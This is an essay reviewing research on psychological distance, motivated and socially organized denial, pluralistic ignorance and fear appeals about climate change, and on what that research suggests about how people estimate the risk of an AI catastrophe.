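*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews opinion polls and earlier studies to find out whether people see climate change as remote. According to *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024), 12 of the 27 polls reviewed showed a consistent majority who thought climate change was already happening, or would be within a few years, in their country and local area. More than 60 percent of Americans believed it would harm people in the United States. In one poll, 82 percent of European respondents, 76 percent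 of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese said it was affecting their everyday lives. In a British poll with a stricter question, only 21 percent said it had already affected them significantly.

Many people have believed for decades that climate change is already happening. In a 1997 Gallup poll cited by the climate news site Grist, 48 percent of respondents thought global warming was already happening. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70 percent considered it a threat to their own country within 20 years, and 41 percent considered it a very serious one. The share has since risen. Three in four adults worldwide now see climate change as a very or somewhat serious threat to their country, the highest level recorded in Lloyd's Register Foundation's poll, according to its report *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026).

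People can think their country is in danger and still feel fairly safe themselves. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 84 studies in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* and found more mixed results than the polls show. In a German survey, people thought themselves less likely than the world's population to suffer health problems from climate change. People in more vulnerable places, such as farmers in Ghana and residents of Peru, felt very close to climate change, while several European and Israeli samples felt more distant from it. Some of these perceptions may be accurate, since a Ghanaian farmer has more to lose from a drought than a Berlin office worker.

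In the interview studies that Keller and colleagues review, farmers, water managers and residents of a flood-prone area were certain that climate change was real but unsure how, when and where it would affect them. Interviewees sometimes deliberately treated it as distant to get some space from its overwhelming consequences. But interviews cannot show how common this defence is, and much of what researchers record as distance may be honest uncertainty about when and where the effects will come.

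The same uncertainty about timing can produce a low probability of catastrophe by a given date. Suppose two women both think there is a 20 percent chance that AI will ever destroy humanity. One expects it in the 2030s if it happens at all, so she puts the chance by 2040 at 20 percent. The other has no idea when it would happen and spreads the chance evenly over the next hundred years, so she puts the chance by 2040 at about 3 percent. She may well say that the danger feels far off without having distanced herself from it out of fear.

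The belief that most people feel far from climate change spread partly through a misreading. Van Valkengoed told Grist that researchers often cite a 2011 British study, "The Psychological Distance of Climate Change", as evidence that people see the problem as remote. However, more than half of its respondents expected to see effects where they lived. Other researchers have cited the study more than 1,300 times. The public makes a similar mistake. Gallup reports that 51 percent of Americans call climate change a very serious threat, but only 10 percent think most others in their country agree. Someone who assumes that other people are treating a threat as distant can therefore be badly wrong.

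### Bringing a threat closer

Studies of climate change have not consistently found that people who feel closer to the threat do more about it, as we would expect if distance kept people from acting. *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023) reports that only nine of the 26 studies that van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed on this question found the link. Some found the reverse, with people more willing to act when they thought the harm would fall on distant communities.

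Of 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, 25 failed to show that this increased action. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell gives the example of studies in which people had similar intentions whether they watched videos about local or distant effects. He argues that campaigns would do better to persuade people that they can act and that their actions will work.

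Some of these experiments may not have changed how close people felt, in which case they provide little evidence about the effects of closeness. Keller and colleagues found that attempts to shift distance had varying success. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, in *Whose house is on fire?*, found that messages presenting climate change as nearer had inconsistent effects on perceived distance.

Two recent experiments avoid this problem. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Americans spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives after a public failure, while an AI system suggested details that fitted their circumstances. In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story's premise was that cuts to research training had led to a 14-month wait for a specialist. In the second, with 894, it was that a cyberattack on satellites had disrupted everyday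 life. Writing the story made the problem feel closer than reading an expert's account of the same issue did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A randomly chosen writer would therefore feel closer to the problem than a randomly chosen reader about 60 percent of the time.

Opinions about policy changed much less evenly, with support rising by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The science-funding effect could have been due to chance when measured against a group who had written about something unrelated. The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject. Those participants may have learned something new, such as how much daily life depends on satellites, without giving up any psychological defence. Few people are likely to have been avoiding the subject of satellite security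 out of dread.

All of this research measures feelings, support or action. How close a threat feels to a person, or how much she does about it, can change while the probability she would state stays the same. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against distance as an explanation of inaction than against distance as a cause of low estimates. But they do remove the main reason for assuming that distance is strong and widespread.

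### Denial as an excuse

People who deny a threat may be protecting themselves from guilt instead of fear. A man who flies abroad several times a year can think well of himself more easily if he believes that humans have little to do with global warming. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested this on 4,000 American adults after a journal had accepted their study plan. They gave some participants a reason to feel guilty and checked whether those participants were more likely to play down the human role in global warming.

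One group of about 800 participants could either let $20 go to a charity fighting climate change or keep the money. A control group could only divide $20 between two such charities. The researchers then unexpectedly asked both groups how many in every 100 climate scientists doubt that people are mainly responsible for recent warming. They paid up to $4 for accuracy, judged against a real survey of scientists. If people make excuses, the group that could keep the money should have reported more doubters.

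Two more groups faced the same choices about money but then chose between a video that followed the science and a slanted one that played down climate change. A fifth group saw the video choice and the money choice on the same page. Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected these people to keep the $20 more often because they knew an excuse was available.

| What the researchers measured | Group expected to show more excuse-making | Comparison group | Difference (95 percent interval) |
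|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists thought to doubt the human cause, out of 100 | 33.3 | 35.6 | −2.2 (−5.3 to 0.8) |
| Participants choosing the slanted video | 49.7% | 51.5% | −1.7 points (−6.7 to 3.2) |
| Participants keeping the $20 | about 44% | about 41% | +2.9 points (−2.0 to 7.8) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the first two ran opposite to the prediction. Poorer participants, whom the researchers expected to feel more tempted, did not make more excuses. The questions seem to have worked, since Republicans in the control groups put the number of doubting scientists 13 higher than Democrats did and chose the slanted video more often (60 percent versus 39 percent).

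The first result allows only a small effect in the predicted direction. If only the 41 percent who kept the money made excuses, and everyone else's answers were unaffected, those who kept it could hardly have raised their answers by more than about 2 points on average. The effect could be larger if giving up the money also changed beliefs. For example, if those who kept it raised their answers by 5 points and those who gave it up lowered theirs by 7, the group's average would fall by about 2 points. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found a hint of this when they looked beyond the average, but they had not planned that analysis.

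Participants also had little to gain by keeping the money. Only one in ten had a chance of a payment, and in the belief groups a computer then picked either the donation or the guess to count. Keeping the $20 was therefore worth $1 on average in those groups, which may not have made anyone feel very guilty. Stoetzer and Zimmermann also suggest that many Americans may regard harming the climate as acceptable, in which case they would need no excuse.

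They think loyalty to a political group may be a stronger motive. In the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024), Zimmermann describes some indications that denying human-made warming is part of certain groups' political identity. The experiment provides little evidence for this. Democrats who could keep the money reported about 4.5 more doubting scientists than Democrats in the control group, and Republicans who could keep it reported about 3.3 fewer than Republicans in the control group, but both differences could be chance. The large gap between the parties could also arise because Democrats and Republicans hear different things about climate science, and researchers cannot assign people to a party at random.

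Nobody in this experiment was frightened, so it doesn't contradict the shock experiments in Amsterdam, where a threat did distort judgments. It is more relevant to people who profit from AI, or use it every day, and might want to believe that it is safe. Researchers could copy the design by letting participants keep a donation meant for AI safety research. They couldn't pay participants for an accurate probability of catastrophe, since nobody knows the answer, but they could pay them for accurately estimating how many AI researchers in a published survey gave a probability above 10 percent.

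### Distance from an AI catastrophe

Some writers on AI now make the claims about the public that climate campaigners made earlier. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers remote from their own experience. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst of all the themes, and jobs and children did best. The test doesn't show why. People might ignore a message about extinction because it frightens them, feels remote, or seems implausible after they have thought about it. The paper's claim that people avoid reminders of death relies on terror management theory, including the 1989 experiments whose main effect later teams have struggled to repeat. The paper also cites polls in which around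 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people refuse to think about it.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how distant people feel from an AI catastrophe in time, place, social relation and likelihood. The nearest evidence concerns jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang told Americans in March 2024 that AI threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. They may not have believed the date, or they may have been alarmed or unconcerned regardless of it.

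Social distance does show up in attitudes to AI and work. According to *Substance or Spectacle?*, nearly three in four American workers worry about AI's effect on workers in general, but only about one in three extend that worry to themselves. Heavy users of AI do so more often, perhaps because they have seen what it can do in their own work. Some workers who feel safe are surely right, but the same reasoning can't apply to extinction, because no one would be spared.

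People are also more concerned about present harms from AI, such as discrimination and lost jobs, than about future threats to humanity, according to a summary of Hoes and Gilardi's research by the Zurich digitalisation initiative DIZH. The research consisted of three experiments with over 10,000 Americans and Britons. The finding fits the idea that extinction feels remote, but people who just think extinction is unlikely would answer the same way.

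A survey could begin to separate honest uncertainty about timing from fearful distancing by asking for the earliest and latest dates people think an AI catastrophe might happen. Someone who is honestly unsure should give a wide range that starts soon. Someone who treats the threat as distant out of fear might give a range that starts late, say in 2080. An engineer who thinks the necessary technology is decades away would also give a late range, but she could say what technology is missing.

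## Denial maintained by a community

People learn from relatives, colleagues and neighbours what to worry about and what to bring up in casual conversation, so a threat that nobody mentions can feel remote even when everybody understands it well. The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel called this the social organization of denial. As Norgaard explains in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, he argued that a community teaches its members what to ignore, and that they come to see it as irrelevant only afterwards. Good manners work similarly, since they include ignoring some of what one notices about other people.

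### A warm winter in Bygdaby

Norgaard built on this idea during fieldwork from June 2000 to May 2001 in a rural community of about 14,000 people in western Norway, which she calls Bygdaby in *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006). She went to meetings, read the newspapers and interviewed 46 people, including farmers, students, shopkeepers and politicians from six local parties. She chose Norway because the usual explanations for public inaction seemed weak there. Norwegians were rich, well educated and politically active, and they read more newspapers than almost anyone else in the world.

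The weather that winter made climate change hard to overlook. November was 5 degrees Celsius warmer than the thirty-year average, and the snow came about two months late. The ski resort opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow, which staff had made by working around the clock for 14 days. The lake did not freeze properly, and a woman walking on it fell through the ice and drowned. Between November and January, Norway's three largest newspapers printed 34 stories on climate change.

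The residents connected these events with global warming. Norgaard met one person who said he was not concerned and a couple who raised doubts, but nobody who dismissed the issue. Yet the subject did not come up at the strategy meetings of the political, volunteer and environmental groups she attended. When she asked people to name the greatest challenges facing their community, their country and the world, they often left it out, and she had to lead them to it by asking about the weather.

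In interviews, people told Norgaard why they avoided thinking about climate change. Vigdis, a student, was often afraid, but only when she sat down and made herself think about it. A mother in her late thirties thought many people told themselves that they could do nothing about it anyway. One man held his hands in front of his eyes as he said that people want to protect themselves a bit. In *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026), the climate researcher Mike Hulme looks back on Norgaard's study and writes that guilt threatened people's idea of who they were, helplessness their belief that they could act, and fear of the future their sense of security. Guilt was a particular problem because Norwegians thought of themselves as simple and close to nature, while their country had tripled its oil and gas production in ten years.

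### Rules about what to notice, feel and say

Norgaard argues that the residents managed these feelings together by following unspoken rules, some of them about what to pay attention to. People in Bygdaby found it more normal to think about what had happened there 200 years ago than about what might happen in 20 years, and they joked that they had eyes in the backs of their heads. Events in northern Norway felt closer to them than events in Rome, which is about as far away. Someone with these habits will rarely think about melting ice caps in 2050, even without trying to avoid the subject.

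Other rules concerned emotion and conversation. People were supposed to be optimistic, stay in control and keep cool, and a person who said at a party that she was frightened for her grandchildren would break all three rules. A remark about the strange weather was acceptable small talk, even if it included the words "climate change", because it required nothing of the listener.

People also had stock stories for when the subject came up. They could say that Norway is a little land, or that the United States produces 25 percent of the world's emissions with 4 percent of its population. They could also repeat the claim, made by the government and the oil companies, that Norwegian gas helps the climate because it replaces dirtier coal. In Cohen's terms, these stories are interpretive denial, and carrying on as before is implicatory denial. Literal denial was almost absent, and it is the only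 one of the three that necessarily lowers the probability a person states.

### From a silence to a lower estimate

Silence could still lower people's estimates indirectly. The steps would run like this:

1. A woman learns something troubling, for example that the lake may never again freeze safely.
2. She feels afraid, and senses that fear is out of place at the table where she is sitting.
3. She makes a joke or changes the subject.
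4. The others hear no alarm and conclude that she is calm, as she concludes about them.
5. Each of them comes to regard worry as unusual and adjusts what seems reasonable to believe.

Norgaard observed something close to the first three steps, and the last two come from research on how people judge one another's opinions. Bénabou's model of shared denial does not rely on any of these steps, because everyone in it can see what the others do and each person is in denial for their own comfort.

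A made-up example shows how much the last two steps could matter. Ten colleagues discuss a possible catastrophe. Five privately give it a 20 percent chance and five give it 1 percent, so their average is 10.5 percent. Four of the worried ones say nothing. The six stated estimates average about 4 percent, and if everybody then moves halfway towards that figure, the group's average falls to about 7 percent, although nobody has misstated a number. The drop depends on listeners ignoring the silent four, and it would disappear if they guessed correctly why those four were silent.

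The same process can raise estimates. If four of the five unworried colleagues keep quiet because doubt is unwelcome in their group, the estimates people hear average about 17 percent, and the group's own average rises to nearly 14 percent. Social pressure can therefore keep estimates high in a community where most members expect disaster as easily as it can keep them low in another.

### How good the evidence is

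Norgaard writes that she cannot prove that denial explains the lack of response in Bygdaby. People rarely notice when they avoid a thought, so they cannot report it reliably, and an observer sees only that a subject did not come up. Local parties may leave global warming out of their meetings because a town council can do little about it. A working parent may not think about it most days for the same reason she doesn't think about her pension.

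Norgaard takes the worry people voiced in interviews as what they really felt, and their silence in daily life as suppression. But she asked direct questions about a serious subject and kept asking, so polite people may have expressed more worry to her than they usually felt. She also chose interviewees partly for how articulate they were and for their rapport with her, so they may not have been typical of the town.

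National surveys are consistent with her account but don't confirm it. The share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40 percent in 1989 to less than 10 percent in 2001, while the scientific evidence grew stronger. Spreading silence could have caused this decline, but so could other worries or the loss of novelty. Respondents weren't asked for a probability in either the surveys or the interviews.

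### Misjudging others, and fear of looking foolish

People in Bygdaby could have known that their neighbours were worried and still followed the rule of not mentioning it. This differs from what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that few others share it. In the 1970s, for example, most white Americans supported desegregation but thought that most others opposed it.

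In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) looked for this error among students at Pennsylvania State University. They used a questionnaire to sort 365 students into six levels of concern about climate change, and 87 percent were alarmed, concerned or cautious. In a separate group of 89, only 30 percent correctly said that most of their fellow students were concerned. The size of this error depends on what "concerned" means, however. Only 47 percent were alarmed or concerned, so a student who didn't count the cautious was right to say that concerned students were a minority.

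Geiger and Swim then asked 305 students, none of whom doubted climate change, to imagine that the conversation during a group project had turned to the weather and that they were thinking of bringing up climate change. Those who knew that most students shared their concern were more willing to do so. In a second study, correcting misperceptions of others' concern made concerned participants more willing to talk about climate change.

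In both studies, students who thought others disagreed with them expected to seem less competent. That expectation accounted for their reluctance to speak, while the expectation of being disliked did not. Swim told Michigan Public (2016) that students kept quiet because they didn't think they knew enough. In earlier research that Geiger and Swim cite, science educators who worried about explaining climate change competently were more likely to avoid discussing it at length with visitors.

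People who fear looking foolish because they know too little should lose that fear by learning the subject, but learning would not help those who fear spoiling the mood. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Isn't Climate Change on More Lips?*, American students told Norgaard that raising climate change would mark them as "boring" or "a nerd". These students seem to have feared for their popularity, unlike the students in Pennsylvania. But the Pennsylvania students were imagining a conversation during an assignment, where seeming clever matters more than it does at a party.

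A larger study found pluralistic ignorance in many countries but much less benefit from correcting it. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries, led by Sandra Geiger, who is not the Geiger of the Pennsylvania study. People underestimated how many of their compatriots accept human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the true figures had little effect. Their willingness to voice their opinion rose by an estimated 0.05 on a standardised scale, with a 90 percent interval from −0.02 to 0.11.

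Part of this underestimate may have nothing to do with silence. Geiger and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones, whatever the subject. They also suggest that the earlier correction worked better because many such experiments, including Geiger and Swim's, gave participants invented figures, which may have been more encouraging than the real ones.

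The correction may have had a weak effect because a conversational rule kept people quiet. People can keep following a rule against gloomy talk even after learning that everyone is gloomy. But the effect would also have been weak if people didn't believe the figures or already spoke as freely as they wished.

There is less evidence for the last step, in which people come to believe what they think others believe. Geiger and Swim cite two studies that link pluralistic ignorance with attitudes moving towards the supposed norm. Those studies concerned opinions on climate change and student drinking, and an attitude to drinking may change more easily than an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

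### Private and public numbers

In a review of Norgaard's *Living in Denial*, Harding (2015) writes that the residents had no interest in deceiving others but many motives to deceive themselves. If so, they would report no more worry in an anonymous survey than when asked in public.

Each explanation leads to a different prediction for a man whose evidence supports 20 percent and whose colleagues never discuss the danger.

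| Why he is quiet | Number he gives in private | Number he gives in front of colleagues | His guess about colleagues' private numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against gloomy talk | About 20 percent | Lower, or a joke | Roughly right |
| The same rule, now absorbed into belief | Low | Low | Low, and right if they have absorbed it too |
| Pluralistic ignorance | About 20 percent | Lower | Too low |
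| Fear of looking foolish | About 20 percent, with little confidence | "I don't know enough to say" | Could be right or wrong |

Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning people to answer anonymously or in front of their group, and asking everyone to guess the group's anonymous average. Low answers in both settings would remain ambiguous, because someone whose evidence supports only 1 percent would say 1 percent in either. Lower answers in front of the group wouldn't settle the matter either, since people might give them to please a boss rather than to cope with fear.

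### AI companies and research groups

People who build AI systems or study their dangers know far more about the subject than the public does, but they can still misjudge how concerned their colleagues are. Geiger and Swim cite a finding that climate scientists, too, underestimate other experts' concern. An AI researcher who hears no one mention extinction at lunch could make the same mistake. In a group that works on catastrophic risk, she could instead overestimate her colleagues' concern if members with doubts kept them to themselves.

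Bygdaby's silence extended to public life. Hulme notes that the residents did not write letters to the editor or pressure politicians. In July 2026, by contrast, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". So many people would probably not have signed if a rule like Bygdaby's kept concern about the technology out of public discussion throughout the industry.

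The letter is weaker evidence about everyday conversation. Signing is easier than raising the subject at lunch, because the signer does not have to see a colleague's dismay, and an employee might sign because the subject is awkward to raise in person. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or feared for their jobs. A signature also does not show what probability the signer would give. To find out whether a company's staff avoid the subject, a researcher would have to sit in on their meetings and lunches for months, as Norgaard did, and also collect anonymous estimates, which she did not.

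The letter could change what employees think is normal. Someone who believed she was alone in her worry now knows of at least 1,100 others. The results from 11 countries suggest this might do little, but those participants learned about strangers who shared their nationality. Geiger and Swim expected people to care more about the opinions of a group they belong to and talk with, which for an engineer means her colleagues. Asking employees for anonymous estimates before and after such a letter would show whether it changed their own numbers or only their guesses about everyone else's.

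## When a frightening message raises perceived risk and when it lowers it

If someone in Bygdaby had broken the rules and told a dinner party how much the warm winter frightened her, the other guests might have become more worried, or they might have decided she was exaggerating. Campaigners face the same uncertainty when they describe a danger in frightening terms to change what people do. Researchers call such messages fear appeals and have studied them since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns.

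Frightened people sometimes defend themselves against the message that frightened them. In 1953, Janis and Feshbach described three ways people do this, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. People stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the subject, for instance by forgetting the message or denying the threat. Of these responses, only denying the threat necessarily lowers the probability a person states.

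### Threat first, then efficacy

In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes when people follow a frightening message's advice and when they defend themselves against the message. It is one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*. The model builds on an older theory in which people try to control either the danger or their own fear.

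When a smoker sees a poster about lung cancer, she first judges the threat, which depends on how bad the disease would be (severity) and how likely she is to get it (susceptibility). If either seems negligible, she has no reason to be afraid and ignores the poster. If both seem high, fear leads her to consider what she could do.

The second judgment is about efficacy. She asks whether quitting would protect her (response efficacy) and whether she is able to quit (self-efficacy). If she answers yes to both, she deals with the danger by trying to quit. If she has already failed five times, she may see no way to reduce the danger, but she can still reduce her fear by avoiding the poster, getting angry with the health ministry, or telling herself that the risk is exaggerated.

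In Witte's model, the threat determines how strongly a smoker responds, and efficacy determines which kind of response it is. A more frightening poster should therefore make a confident smoker try harder to quit and make one who feels hopeless more defensive. This matches Lazarus's findings about coping, but the model also predicts that the same message can move two people in opposite directions.

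### What the model predicts about a number

Susceptibility is a judgment of probability, so a person has to think a danger is fairly likely before she becomes frightened enough to deny it. A woman who gives human extinction from AI a 5 percent chance might read a persuasive warning, move to 20 percent, find that unbearable, and settle on 2 percent. A survey taken the next day would record only the 2 percent. A milder warning might have moved her to 10 percent and left her there. If she thinks nobody can do anything about the danger, her estimate should rise as warnings get stronger, up to a point, and then fall.

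| How she sees the threat after the message | Predicted response | Likely effect on her stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Small or irrelevant to her | Ignores the message | Little change |
| Large, and she can help prevent it | Acts on the danger | Rises |
| Large, and nothing she does would help | Defends herself against fear | Falls if she denies the threat, but may stay high if she only avoids thinking about it |

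The last row makes the model hard to refute using stated probabilities alone, because a hopeless person whose estimate stays high may be coping in another way.

People can also have a good reason to lower an estimate after learning that something can be done about the danger. A smoker who quits is less likely to get lung cancer. Suppose a man thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 20 percent if companies develop it without interference and 2 percent if governments restrain them. If he gives restraint a 10 percent chance, his overall estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 percent. A message that persuades him that restraint has a 50 percent chance lowers his estimate to 11 percent, without any denial. A researcher looking for defensive denial should therefore ask people for the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, because a hopeful message about governments gives them no reason to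 change that estimate.

### What the reviews of fear appeals found

In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fear appeals that combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction the senders wanted, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. These results are evidence against the view that frightening messages generally lower perceived risk.

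But an average can hide a minority who react defensively. If 70 of 100 people raise their estimates by 10 points after a message and 30 lower theirs by 10, the average rises by 4 points and the message looks successful. To find the defensive 30, researchers need to know beforehand what sets them apart, such as low efficacy.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises a dispute in which Kok and colleagues held that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and other critics argued that they trigger defensive reactions. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants on preventing infectious diseases, in which messages about the benefits of a precaution persuaded people more than messages about the losses from neglecting it. This is only indirect evidence about fear, since a message can mention a loss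 without alarming anyone.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals mostly had favourable effects on people's attitudes and intentions, and on whether they looked for information or spoke up for vaccination. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to uptake.

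These reviews are a limited guide to how people respond to warnings of extinction, because health campaigns usually offer a remedy, such as getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. A warning that AI may kill everyone offers most readers nothing comparable. It therefore falls under the part of Witte's model that covers threats people feel unable to avert, where vaccination campaigns provide the least evidence. The reviews also mainly cover attitudes, intentions and behaviour, not estimates of the danger.

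### Dire messages and belief in a just world

The best-known evidence that a frightening message can reduce belief in a large shared threat comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They argued that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable, and that when news of catastrophic warming threatens this belief, people can protect it by doubting that the warming is real. Their idea differs from Witte's because the message threatens a belief about the world, which matters even to someone who feels personally safe.

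The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, researchers measured how sceptical 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley were about global warming. They also measured the students' belief in a just world, using statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve". All the students then read a news article that opened with the same scientific data. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. The apocalyptic ending made students more sceptical, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world. The hopeful ending made those strong believers less sceptical.

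In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change the belief itself. They had 45 people, recruited online, unscramble sentences suggesting either that justice always prevails or that it often does not. Everyone then watched two campaign videos. Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a train speeding towards a small girl in one and anxious children imitating a ticking clock in the other. The people whose sentences suggested that justice always prevails then scored 29 percent higher on scepticism than the other group and were 21 percent less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

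The scepticism questions included "How solid is the evidence that the earth is warming?", which comes closer to a stated probability than most measures in this field. But the groups of about 22 people were even smaller than the average group in the studies of death reminders, so only a large effect could have reached statistical significance. Everyone in the second experiment saw the frightening videos, so comparing the groups measures the effect of the sentences but cannot show whether a calmer film would have produced less scepticism.

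The researchers later questioned the result themselves. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect their effects reliably. They also said public opinion had changed since 2011 and proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 participants. The abstract describes this plan but reports no results.

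Both men also co-wrote a later paper, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). Its five replications, with 3,216 participants, found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade people. The abstract does not name the three, so this can't be counted as a failed replication of the just-world experiments. The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The effects differed little between Republicans and Democrats. Belief in a just world is a different trait from party loyalty, but the similar effects across parties give some reason to doubt that messages often push different kinds of people in opposite directions.

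Findings that a frightening message raises perceived risk can fail to replicate. In 2018, Skurka and others found that a threatening climate message raised young adults' perception of risk and their intention to become activists. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the study with a preregistered plan in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, quotes their conclusion that the main effects did not reappear. This evidence suggests that a single short message may often leave people's estimates of risk about the same.

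### Two tournaments of climate messages

Large experiments that compare many messages give a better idea of what a gloomy one does. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group that read a literary passage. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies against it, and willingness to share a fact about it on social media. Participants could also search up to eight pages for certain combinations of digits, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

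The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other. It had no clear effect on belief in climate change, even among sceptics, though the Berkeley experiments would lead us to expect a backlash. Support for climate policy did fall after the message among people whose initial belief was low to moderate. They may have resented the attempt to scare them, which needn't change how likely they think the danger is.

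Participants who saw the gloomy message also planted fewer trees than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid consequences of climate change may make one person's effort seem futile, which Witte would call low response efficacy. But the exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest, and the tree task came last, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. An appeal to work together also reduced tree planting.

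Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 strategies on 7,624 American adults. In one, participants imagined and wrote about themselves living in a bad future that people could have prevented. This raised fear, anger and perceived risk, and it increased intentions to drive less, donate and take other climate action more than any other strategy did. Imagining the same kind of future for a fictional character had a smaller effect.

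This seems to support Witte's model, because the frightening future was preventable. But Sinclair and colleagues did not test an unpreventable one, so we can't tell how that would affect perceived risk. Also, the two strategies that raised self-efficacy most, writing to a child who would read the letter as an adult and listing the personal benefits of climate action, did not raise perceived risk.

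In the only other strategy that raised perceived risk, participants chose something they could do themselves, such as flying less, and planned how to do it. Perhaps people are more willing to take a threat seriously once they have a plan. They may also have thought about the subject for longer, or inferred from being asked to make a plan that the situation must be serious. People may not act on their plans, however. In the 63-country tournament, the messages generally made people more willing to share a post, but none led them to plant more trees than the control group. Sinclair and colleagues did not check whether anyone drove less.

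### Ranking warnings about AI

Extinction ranked last in a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. They expect most of the public to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, partly because people avoid thoughts of death. They therefore advise campaigners not to lead with extinction. The test supports this advice better than it supports their explanation of why people would dismiss the message.

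The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Forcing people to choose gives a clear ranking, but some theme has to come last even if every message makes people more willing to act. The study also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it can't show that extinction messages backfire. A woman who thinks extinction is quite likely might still find a message about her son's job more moving than one about extinction.

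The ranking is some evidence against the fear-of-death explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than messages about extinction, inequality or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to current worries about global security. If so, people can attend to a deadly threat when it seems real to them, and deadliness alone does not explain why extinction came last. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that avoidance of death affects how people respond to AI warnings.

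### Estimates before and after an extinction message

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in 2024. Some people read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

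The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophic harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had set off widespread denial, the ratings should have fallen.

Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which combines two questions. Someone could therefore give a higher rating after becoming more convinced that AI could destroy humanity, without thinking it more likely to do so. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years, but the article's main text gives no estimate of how much the extinction headlines changed that rating for extinction. Five headlines are also a mild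 threat, perhaps too mild to provoke a defensive response.

Researchers could adapt this design to test Witte's model. One group would read a strong extinction warning, a second would read the same warning followed by a realistic account of what governments could do and how a citizen could push for it, and a third would read nothing. All three would then state the probability of catastrophe if nobody intervenes. The model predicts that defensive people who read only the warning will give lower figures than those who also read about remedies, and possibly lower than those who read nothing. If people are just weighing evidence, the two reading groups should give about the same figure, unless the account of remedies contains new arguments about the danger.

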